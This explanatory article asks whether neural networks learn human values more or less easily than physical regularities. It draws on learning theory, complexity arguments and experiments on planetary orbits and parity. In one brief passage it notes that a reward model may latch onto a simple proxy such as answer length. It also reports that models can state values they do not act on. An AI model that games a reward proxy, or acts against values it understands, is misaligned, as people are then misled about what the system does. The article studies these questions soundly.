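# Are human values easier or harder for neural networks to learn than the physical world?

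## What it means for values to be more or less learnable than a world model

Human values are what people want, approve of and hold themselves to, such as a liking for quiet streets, the judgment that promises should be kept, and the custom of queuing. Neural networks, which are used in chatbots and in many programs that forecast weather or steer robots, are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They are very good at learning regularities in the physical world. It is harder to say whether they learn human values more or less easily, partly because "learning values" and "easily" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on the meaning.

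The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. If values are harder to learn than the physical world, a system will tend to become competent before it learns what people want that competence used for. But if values are easy to learn for a system that already understands the world, much of the problem is getting the system to act on values it has already learned.

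### Why a learner needs a bias

A neural network's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine its output for every input. Engineers set the parameters at random, run training examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and use calculus to find the small change in each parameter that would reduce the error. They make those changes and repeat the process, often millions of times. Modern networks have so many parameters that they can fit almost any training set perfectly, so a perfect fit is little evidence of how well the network will do on other examples.

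In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rules that assign a yes or a no to every combination of seven yes/no inputs. For each rule, the training data covered 64 of the 128 possible combinations. About 2 × 10¹⁹ different rules fit those 64 perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64. To do better, it needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

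The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. In a version David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible yes/no problems with equal weight. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a closely related result by counting. If a rule assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ possible rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly one in k of those rules gives each label, so the data don't favour any label over another.

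Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18, fits the same three observations and gives 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because guessing the next problem from the previous ones is itself a learning problem and the same count applies.

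The standard reply is that real-world problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use Kolmogorov complexity to make this argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x in some fixed programming language. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small K, because a one-line program prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits. Most strings can barely be compressed, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn.

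Real data are compressible, and neural networks tend to favour compressible rules. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised well on them. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the formula behind them got longer. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured repetitive output.

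That evidence alone doesn't show that the bias towards simplicity is why networks do well on new cases. Mingard and colleagues came closer to showing this when they weakened the bias by changing how widely the starting parameters were spread. The altered networks still fit their training data perfectly, but did much worse on new cases when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. This matters for values because the bias helps only if the thing to be learned is simple in the right way. The next section covers an argument from physics that natural laws are simple in this way, but whether human judgments are too is an open question.

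### Simple relative to what

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data have low complexity, but they ask what that complexity is relative to. The shortest description of the text of *Hamlet*, for example, depends on what the recipient already has. It might be a compressed file, a one-line download command for a computer with Internet access, or just the title for someone who knows the play by heart.

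The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. For example, K(*Hamlet*), the length with no input, is large, but K(*Hamlet* | a library with a catalogue) is roughly the length of a shelf mark, because the program only has to look the play up.

There is no neutral measure of how learnable something is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a review of attempts to build a universal learner, restates Hilary Putnam's argument that for any prediction program, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next digit to which the program gave no more than an even chance. Every workable learner therefore fails on some sequences. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a different worry, that some of the simplicity in data may come from the people who classify, collect and tidy them. This seems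 a real concern for data about values, because a survey with five tick-boxes will yield simple-looking answers whatever the respondents' values are like.

### Predicting, representing and adopting values

A world model is a learned representation of the state of the world and the rules by which it changes, in a form that can be used to make new predictions. Definitions vary, however. The survey *World Models* (2026) includes the effects of an agent's actions, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only the current state. For them, accurate prediction is not enough. A program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a giant lookup table of moves, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. They test instead whether a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal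 activity, as one might read a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan.

The same distinction applies to values. A network *predicts* values if it correctly forecasts human judgments, such as which of two apologies people will find sincere. It *represents* them if it holds them internally in some simple form rather than as a collection of memorised cases. It *adopts* them if they guide what it does. In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett similarly distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. His categories match these only loosely, because specifying values in his sense requires a function that people can openly consult, while a representation may stay hidden inside the network.

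Reward models show why the difference matters in practice. To build one, developers record which of two outputs people prefer and train a network to give the preferred output a higher score. The reward model predicts human judgments but takes no actions. Developers then train a second network to produce outputs that score well, in the hope that it will adopt the judgments the reward model predicts.

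Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured something close to this gap using 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. When they named a value, such as security or benevolence, and asked for the action that fit it best, four language models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. When they told the models to play a person who holds that value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6%. Across ten models, the values expressed in a model's questionnaire answers correlated only weakly (0.32) with those reflected in its choices. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in dialogues, even when the models reasoned explicitly before answering.

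These results support distinguishing between predicting values and adopting them, though perhaps less strongly than the titles suggest. Playing a role is a poor proxy for having a value, and the human volunteers in the Reddit study reached a correlation of only 0.41 themselves.

### Four meanings of "more learnable"

One thing may be more learnable than another because a learner needs **fewer examples** of it. Description length has a direct bearing here. With probability 1 − δ, by a bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, a rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

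√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the rule's description in bits. For 99% confidence that the gap is under five percentage points, a 1,000-bit rule calls for about 140,000 examples and a 100-bit rule for about 15,000. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and real learners often get by on less. Examples also differ in price. Any camera supplies physical data by the hour, but a considered moral judgment takes a person, so values could need fewer examples than physics and still cost more to teach.

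It may instead have a **shorter description**, in the sense of K(x) or K(y|x). Researchers sometimes find a single direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how good or bad something is, but this doesn't show that goodness is simple, because the direction is a short description only given the rest of the network. A commenter on the post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that a network probably has one direction for "elephant" too, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. Another point from the same discussion is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. With unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough to describe human values, because simple physical laws eventually produced humans, but no actual learner can use that description.

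"More learnable" can also mean **wider generalisation**, where what a network learned in training keeps working out-of-distribution, in situations that differ in kind from the training ones. The bound above doesn't cover this, since it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old. A preference for simple rules doesn't reliably help either. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the same preference that helps networks on familiar data also leads them to shortcuts that fail elsewhere. For example, a reward model might learn that people like long answers, which is simple and mostly true but fails when a question needs only a short one. The article *Complexity of value* argues that values will generalise less well than facts, because factual reasoning has a simple core that carries over to new questions and values have none.

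The last consideration is **correction by later experience**. A robot that misjudges whether ice will bear its weight finds out. But a robot with a sound model of the world and a mistaken value may see all its predictions come true, and get no evidence from the physical world that the value is wrong. People can tell it, and a network that merely *predicts* human approval does get corrected, because a wrong forecast about people fails as visibly as a wrong forecast about ice. The difference arises when a system has to adopt values as well as predict them, because a system that already acts on the wrong value can believe people's complaints without changing what it does.

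### What a world model already contains

If "world model" means a complete model of the world, human values cannot be harder to learn than the world model. People are part of the world, and a complete model has to predict what they will say, choose and protest against, so it already contains their values in some form. The post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* makes this point about a perfect description of the universe, and treats learning the values as the easy step and acting on them as the hard one. Something similar happens in small, imperfect models. Li and colleagues cite a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, presumably because pleased and displeased people write different words.

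If W is the world model and V the values, then K(V) is at most K(W) + K(V|W), plus a small term for combining the two programs. The informative quantity is K(V|W), which measures how much one must add to the world model to specify the values.

An imaginary island has 16 residents and 64 possible situations. In each situation, each resident either approves or disapproves of lighting a fire on the beach. The judgments follow no pattern, so each resident's list takes 64 bits and no program can shorten it. If the tides, the weather and the woodpile take 2,000 bits to describe, a full model of the island, including all 16 lists, takes 2,000 + 16 × 64 = 3,024 bits.

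The values of one resident, Ana, are simpler than this world, at 64 bits against 3,024, but any part is simpler than the whole that contains it. If we instead compare Ana's list with a 30-bit law of the tides, values look harder than physics, so we learn little about values from either comparison.

Now suppose a learner already has the island model. The model contains Ana's list, so the learner only needs to find out which of the 16 lists is hers. Specifying it takes 4 bits, plus a short fixed instruction to read the list out. The learner can also need fewer examples. Without the model, Ana's verdicts on 63 situations give no information about the 64th, which is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. With the model, each well-chosen verdict can eliminate half of the remaining candidates, so four might be enough.

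The island example makes the problem easier in one respect, because its model keeps 16 lists and "Ana's values" plainly means one of them. Suppose the model instead holds four lists per resident, for what each one says, does, says in front of the neighbours, and would endorse after long thought. Picking one of the 64 lists then takes 6 bits. If the target is the majority view of some group of residents, and the learner must also work out whose view counts, there are 65,535 possible groups. Picking one takes about 16 bits, which is still little information.

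A learner may need many examples to tell two sets of values apart, even when little information separates them. Suppose that what Ana says and what she would endorse after long thought differ in just two of the 64 situations. One bit is enough to specify which of the two lists is meant, but ten situations drawn at random will miss both of the differing ones 71% of the time. Ana's verdicts on those ten then fit both lists perfectly, and the learner's inductive bias determines which list it learns.

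## Why data from the physical world suit neural networks

A black-and-white picture of nine pixels can take 2⁹ = 512 forms. There are 2⁵¹² ways to label every form "cat" or "not cat", or about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) uses this count to show that learning would be hopeless if all labellings were equally likely. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256 to the power of a million forms, a number with more than 2.4 million digits. A table giving the chance that each form shows a cat would need an entry for every one, yet networks with a few million parameters tell cats from dogs very well.

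A small network can express only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, so the rules people care about must mostly fall within that fraction. Some physicists explain this by arguing that the laws that produce the data are simple in ways that a small network can copy. This is the argument from physics.

### Turning probabilities into energies

A neuron in an artificial network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, but it may need an impractically large number of neurons. The argument from physics is about when a small number is enough.

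The Hamiltonian is the physicist's formula for the energy of a system in terms of variables such as positions or pressures. At a fixed temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises. With suitable units, and leaving aside a constant, the energy is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability, H(x) = −ln p(x). The same formula can be used to define a Hamiltonian for any kind of data from its probabilities. For photographs, this means that the less probable a picture is, the higher its energy.

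Suppose H_cat(x) is the energy of picture x among cat pictures, and H_dog(x) is its energy among dog pictures. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives odds of e^(H_dog − H_cat) to one that x shows a cat. A picture with energy 3 among cats and 5 among dogs has an 88% probability of showing a cat. Most image classifiers already end with a step that converts energies into probabilities, so the hard part is computing H, and the network's size depends on how complicated H is.

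One can write H as a sum of terms that involve more and more variables at once:

H(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The order of an interaction is the number of variables it combines, counting a squared variable twice. A first-order rule adds up the separate effects of individual variables, and a second-order rule also includes the effects of pairs.

Networks add easily, but these terms call for multiplication. Four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers u and v. If σ is the neuron's curve, and it is smooth and bends at zero, then

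uv ≈ [σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(v−u)] / 4σ″(0).

The constant and linear terms of the curve cancel, leaving mainly the squared term, which gives the product because (u+v)² − (u−v)² = 4uv. With the exponential function as the curve, multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.02017 instead of 0.02. Shrinking both inputs tenfold and scaling the answer back up cuts the error about a hundredfold. The gate can therefore be made as accurate as needed without adding neurons, and an H with few terms needs only a small network.

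### Low order, locality and symmetry

An arbitrary H has far too many terms. If the variables are n yes/no facts, H can have one term for every subset of them, or 2ⁿ terms. Physical laws need far fewer, for three reasons.

The Hamiltonians used in physics have **low order**. The Hamiltonian of the Standard Model, the best current theory of elementary particles, has order four. The approximations that physicists use for electromagnetism, fluids and magnets have orders from two to four. There is some reason to expect low orders outside physics too, because the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve, whose negative logarithm has order two.

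They also have **locality**, which means that each variable depends directly only on its near neighbours in space or time, so most of the possible pairs of variables drop out of H. And they have **symmetry**, which means that the same rule holds everywhere, so one number can replace thousands.

Take a microphone that records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments.

| What one assumes about H | Parameters |
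|---|---|
| Order four at most | about 42 billion |
| Order two at most | 501,501 |
| Order two, neighbouring moments only | 2,000 |
| The same, with one rule for all moments | 3 |

The 501,501 parameters are one constant, 1,000 single readings, 1,000 squares and 499,500 pairs. Locality leaves the constant, the squares and 999 neighbouring pairs, a total of 2,000. Symmetry then gives all the squares one shared strength and all the neighbouring pairs another, which leaves 3. These totals omit the single readings, which drop out if one measures pressure from its average. Including them would raise the totals to 3,000 and 4. The same three steps reduce the Standard Model to 32 parameters.

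Symmetry saves computing time as well. A linear operation on 1,000 readings normally takes a million multiplications, but about 10,000 are enough if the operation treats every moment alike.

A learner has a physics-shaped prior if its inductive bias favours rules that are low-order, local, symmetric and built up in levels. Engineers deliberately built some of this bias into convolutional networks, the classic design for processing photographs. These networks apply the same weights to each small window of an image.

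### Why depth helps

The levels exist because physical data arise in stages, each of which depends only on the one before. In cosmology, for example, about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of the ripples in the early universe. Those ripples determine the pattern of the oldest light, our galaxy adds radio noise to it, and a satellite records the result in about 10¹² measurements.

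One can recover the ten numbers by undoing the stages one at a time, and a theorem guarantees that this loses no information beyond what the random steps had already destroyed. A deep network can do the same with one or a few layers per stage, keeping a summary at each stage and discarding the rest. For example, to predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, one can replace the positions and speeds of about 10²³ particles with a temperature.

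However, which summary is good depends on the question. Knowing the liquid's temperature doesn't help someone determine whether it is poisonous. A network that has learned the right summaries for predicting physical events may therefore have discarded information that people care about.

Doing a deep network's computation in a single layer can take far more neurons. A deep network can multiply n numbers with about 4n neurons by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs, and so on. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons. For 32 numbers, the deep network needs about 128 neurons and the single-layer network needs about 4.3 billion.

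That comparison has limited relevance to physics. At order four, the highest in the physical examples, 4n and 2ⁿ are both 16, so depth saves little or nothing on any single term. The case for depth has to rest on the chain of stages, in which simple steps combine into a complicated whole.

### Where the argument is weakest

These arguments concern what a network can express and how large it must be to do so, not whether training will find such a compact solution. Proponents accept that a network trained on data with an exactly low-order H will probably not reproduce that H, because data are limited and training is imperfect. Experiments are needed to determine, for instance, whether a network trained on planetary orbits learns the law of gravity.

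The argument also assumes that the data include the variables that make H simple. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to predict rain or sun, and four neighbours each follow it 88% of the time when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the data include the forecast, H needs only four second-order terms, one linking each neighbour to the forecast. Deleting the forecast from the data doesn't change how the neighbours behave, but H for the neighbours alone has a second-order term for each of the six pairs, plus a fourth-order term about 60% as strong as each pair term. More neighbours would add terms of still higher order.

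Proponents concede the general point that discarding variables from a simple system, or observing only jumbled combinations of them, usually produces complicated data. Shuffling the microphone's readings would likewise destroy their locality. This seems a minor problem for a camera, whose pixels arrive in a sensible order, but a serious one for values. A survey that records what people chose, without their reasons or circumstances, may make their values hard to discern, just as deleting the forecast makes the umbrellas hard to explain.

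Proponents expect data that people make, such as drawings, text and music, to have more complex Hamiltonians than simple physical systems, but still to resemble natural data far more than random functions. They offer no measurement to support this. A chain of simple physical steps in the brain leads to every human judgment, but this doesn't help much, because a description at that level could be far too long for a learner to use.

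### How many examples locality saves

More recent theory covers learning as well as expression. If a learner can assume only that a rule has no sudden jumps, its error falls roughly as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many examples, which is impossible in practice for a thousand inputs. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

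*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis (Favero, 2025), studies convolutional networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, a limit that makes the mathematics manageable. If the true rule is a sum of contributions from small patches of the input, and the network's windows are large enough to cover those patches, then how quickly the error falls with more examples depends on the size of the window, not the input. With windows of five readings and the same weak assumption about smoothness, halving the error would take about 2⁵ = 32 times as many examples, however long the recording.

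Symmetry helps much less. Using the same weights in every window leaves the rate unchanged. In earlier results that Favero cites, symmetry typically saves a factor equal to the number of symmetric positions, so perhaps a thousandfold for a thousand readings, which is useful but tiny next to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Moral situations have nothing like a photograph's symmetry under shifts, but if this carries over to values, that matters much less than whether each judgment splits into parts that depend on only a few facts.

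The thesis also shows that in the same limit, where the weights barely move during training, deep convolutional networks fail to efficiently learn rules with long-range, many-level structure. This happens even when a network of the same shape generated the data, so a perfect match between the network and the rule does not guarantee efficient learning.

Networks whose weights move further during training can do better. Favero uses an artificial language in which each high-level symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, over several levels, until it becomes a string of visible symbols. The number of examples needed to learn the language's rules grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The network detects that certain groups of symbols appear in similar contexts, and treats them as versions of one hidden symbol. The visible symbols depend on one another in patterns that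 involve many symbols at once, but once the network has the hidden symbols, it needs only pairwise relationships.

This theory predicts that a network with little training will get local details right but not the overall structure. Favero found this pattern in text and image generators, whose output became coherent over longer distances as they trained. A simpler theory, which describes data only by correlations between pairs of visible variables, predicts that networks learn the broad structure first.

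The artificial language is tidier than any real one, with perfectly regular branching and no rules that depend on wider context. The experiments also concern the structure of text, which differs somewhat from the structure of the judgments people express in it. Still, they make the problem of missing variables seem less hopeless, because they show that a network can sometimes reconstruct the variables it needs.

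### Locality that comes from the brain

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, also attribute most of deep networks' advantage to locality, but they doubt that the locality comes from physics. They study functions that combine their inputs a few at a time. For example, eight numbers might go into four small functions of two inputs each, whose outputs go into two more, and then into one. To reach an error ε on a function of n inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) neurons, where m measures the function's smoothness. A deep network whose structure matches the function's needs about (n−1)ε^(−2/m). For eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million neurons against 700, ignoring constant factors. The small functions can differ from one another, so the advantage doesn't depend on symmetry.

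Poggio and colleagues point out that whether the rules people want to learn have this form depends on the question as well as the data. For example, whether a photograph contains a face and whether it has an even number of white pixels are very different questions about the same pixels. They also note that local steps, repeated often enough, can carry out any computation, so local methods could in principle work in a world whose laws were not local, though perhaps not efficiently.

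Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the locality comes from the brain. A neuron cannot connect to every other neuron, so brains have to work in local steps. On this account, evolution kept the organisms whose local methods solved their important problems well enough, and the way people now talk and ask questions reflects this wiring. They admit that neither this nor the physical explanation is rigorous yet.

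The argument from physics is a theory about things like magnets and sound waves, and it is doubtful that it extends to values. Values are a central case for the brain account, if it is right, because judgments about fairness come from the same wiring as judgments about faces. The conjecture is weaker for values that took shape over centuries of argument and bargaining, which no single brain produced.

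Roberts offers a third possibility, that physics seems simple partly because people can only ask simple questions about it. A theory of N parts that can interact in any combination has about 2^N parameters, and measuring them would take nearly every experiment anyone could do, leaving nothing to predict. Limiting interactions to small groups, then to neighbours, and then requiring the same rule everywhere reduces the number to a constant, much as it did for the microphone. But people are also limited to local experiments, and questions that involve a large share of the universe's parts at once are as meaningless to them as noise.

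### Compositional sparsity

A broader explanation relies on the structure of efficient computation rather than on physics or brains. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if one can build it from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and if the number of these smaller functions grows only polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property, because a computer can carry out any efficient calculation with a circuit of simple gates that each have only a few inputs. Poggio (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, replaces each gate with a small, fixed group of neurons, which gives a deep network whose size grows only polynomially with the number of digits of precision.

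People make most moral judgments within seconds. If a computer could imitate that process efficiently, moral judgments are compositionally sparse, and some deep network of manageable size can express them. This is true even if the judgments are not low-order. For example, whether a list of yes/no answers contains an even number of yeses depends on all the answers jointly, which is the highest order possible, but a chain of two-input gates can compute it easily.

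Compositional sparsity is shared by all efficiently computable functions, including good ciphers, which are designed so that examples reveal nothing about the key. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem showing that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. So compositional sparsity is a good reason to think that a network can express human values, but very little reason to think that it can learn them.

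A rule seems easier to learn when knowing its simpler parts is enough to make partly correct predictions. Danhofer and colleagues discuss "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is randomly +1 or −1. A network can learn x₁ first, then the pair, then the triple. If the rule is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single variable or pair helps predict the answer, and learning is much slower. Some moral judgments look like staircases. Breaking a promise usually counts against someone, but counts less if it saved a life, so a learner who knows only about the promise is already partly right. A rule would be much harder to learn if no fact helped predict the judgment until all the others were known, even if the rule were just as short.

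Examples of intermediate steps also help. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it gets training data for each of the small functions that make it up, and they suggest that ordinary text supplies many such steps. People often write down their reasons along with their judgments. This would make values easier to learn from text than from choices alone if the stated reasons are the steps that actually led to the judgments, which is far from certain.

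### A general preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues' argument assumes even less structure. In one experiment, they turned tables into images by making each column one pixel and leaving the rest of the image blank. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so neighbouring pixels have no special connection, and the images lack the locality and symmetry that a convolutional network assumes. The networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues then compressed the trained networks and used the compressed lengths to calculate a guarantee like the square-root bound given earlier. The guaranteed error was close to the error they measured on new cases, so a preference for short descriptions can account for almost all of the networks' success.

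This result counts against any version of the argument from physics that requires a network to share the structure of its data. It is also mildly encouraging about values, because one of the tasks was to predict clicks, which are human choices, though they reveal fairly little about what people value. The experiment doesn't show that the mismatch was harmless, since a network with better-suited assumptions might have done as well with fewer examples.

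Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues suggests how a learner can prefer low order without being limited to it. They fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each term that rose with the square of its degree. The result was at least as good as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and about as good as an unrestricted one when data were plentiful. Image networks show a similar pattern. Favero notes that vision transformers, a newer design, match or beat convolutional networks after training on enough data, even though they lack their small windows.

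A prior that suits physics but fits values badly would then make values harder, but not impossible, to learn. How much harder depends on how far value data depart from low-order, local structure, and on whether learning the simpler parts of a judgment already reduces the network's error.

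## Whether trained networks actually learn physical laws

The argument from physics is about what a small network can express, but it also suggests that, in training, a network with a physics-shaped prior should learn low-order patterns before high-order ones. Experiments largely confirm this. But networks often predict a physical system well without finding the law that governs it, even for a system as simple as a planet orbiting a star.

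### Low-order patterns come first

The simplest statistics of a collection of photographs are the average brightnesses of individual pixels. The next simplest are the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers rely on averages and covariances early in training and use higher-order statistics only later.

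Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing photographs of one kind of object, such as aeroplanes. They changed the photographs as little as possible while making their averages and covariances match those of another kind, such as birds. A network guessing among the ten kinds of object would pick the second kind 10% of the time, and one that recognised the original object would almost never pick it. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one network picked it over 40% of the time. By the end of training, the networks were less sensitive to the edits.

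Language models learn in a similar order. In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single words, two-word sequences, three-word sequences and so on. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn interactions among a few words before interactions among more. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same progression in over 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers.

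The latest work extends this to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, compared how well a network removed noise from real photographs and from random images that shared only the photographs' averages and covariances. The network did equally well on both for about the first thousand training steps, then began to do better on the photographs.

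Bardone and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network and data with d variables, that learning a second-order pattern requires a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while learning a fourth-order pattern requires at least on the order of d³. With 100 variables, that is about a hundred examples compared with a million, ignoring constant factors. But if the two patterns have related hidden causes, the number of examples required for the fourth-order pattern is also proportional to d, presumably because learning the easy pattern helps the network find the hard one. Staircase functions are easy to learn for much the same reason.

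### Why parity is so hard to learn

Parity, or whether a count is odd or even, is the standard example of a rule with no easy pattern to start from. Suppose a lamp is wired to 100 switches, some of which may do nothing, and is on when an odd number of the others are up. The rule takes at most 100 bits to describe, one for each switch. Each observation gives an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can usually find the rule by solving these equations after little more than 100 observations.

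Ordinary training still fails. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. If all 100 switches matter, 101 neurons are enough to represent the rule. But training adjusts a neuron's weights according to how the neuron's activity correlates with the right answer, averaged over examples. Seeing 99 of the switches gives no information about the lamp, so a neuron with random weights has almost no correlation with it. The square of that correlation is on average below 6e⁻²⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Telling so small a correlation from chance would take at least six billion random observations, so the weights change more or less at random.

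The proof covers a version of training that adds a little noise at each step. Some networks contrived for the purpose can learn parity, in effect by solving the equations, but they would be impractical for anything else.

Parities of fewer variables are easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, a 2025 paper on training language models to reason, summarises the theory for methods that learn from averages. If k of the d variables matter, such methods need on the order of d^(k−1) examples. With 100 switches, they need about 100 examples if two of the switches matter, 10,000 if three do, and 10 billion if six do.

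*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a parity is simple to describe once one knows which variables matter, but training has to find those variables. The same could be true of human values.

Intermediate steps make a large difference to what a network learns. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on parities of eight inputs, and were at chance on longer ones. When the training data also gave the running answer after each input, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7%, though the other three stayed at chance. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) give a theoretical reason in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. Their guaranteed limit on the error grows linearly with the number of inputs if the network writes out its steps, but exponentially if it doesn't.

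Moral judgments avoid this difficulty if they have a staircase structure, in which learning the simpler parts makes the more complex parts easier to learn. Rules with exceptions to exceptions are more like parity functions, and step-by-step explanations of people's verdicts should help a great deal with learning them.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict the positions of planets would learn Newton's law.

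The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions became very accurate, even 100 steps ahead, where its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

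Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions.

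Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two objects is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and for another it found sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The program found a different formula for each of the five samples, and three of the formulas didn't include distance.

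The details of these formulas probably mean little, because a search program will return some formula for almost any data. It matters more that the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, which could have kept the network from learning it. But Vafa and colleagues revealed the true force at two moments in each test orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses matter. The formula that fitted its predictions was m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

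In a smaller test, they gave three language models from 2025 the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' guesses of the force at the other moments were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a model can know a law from textbooks, as these surely did, without recognising where it applies.

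### The inductive bias probe

A wrong force law shows that the network did not use one particular quantity. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues designed the **inductive bias probe**, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. A network that has learned a world model should generalise in terms of the states in that model.

Suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. Researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on some sequences, each paired with the label of its final square. They record which labels the network predicts for other sequences, then repeat the process with many new sets of random labels.

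The probe has two measures. *Respecting state* is high if sequences that end on the same square get the same predicted label, and *distinguishing state* is high if sequences that end on different squares don't consistently get the same label. On both measures, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is an uninformative one. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always predicts the label 1 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing, while one that guesses at random does the reverse.

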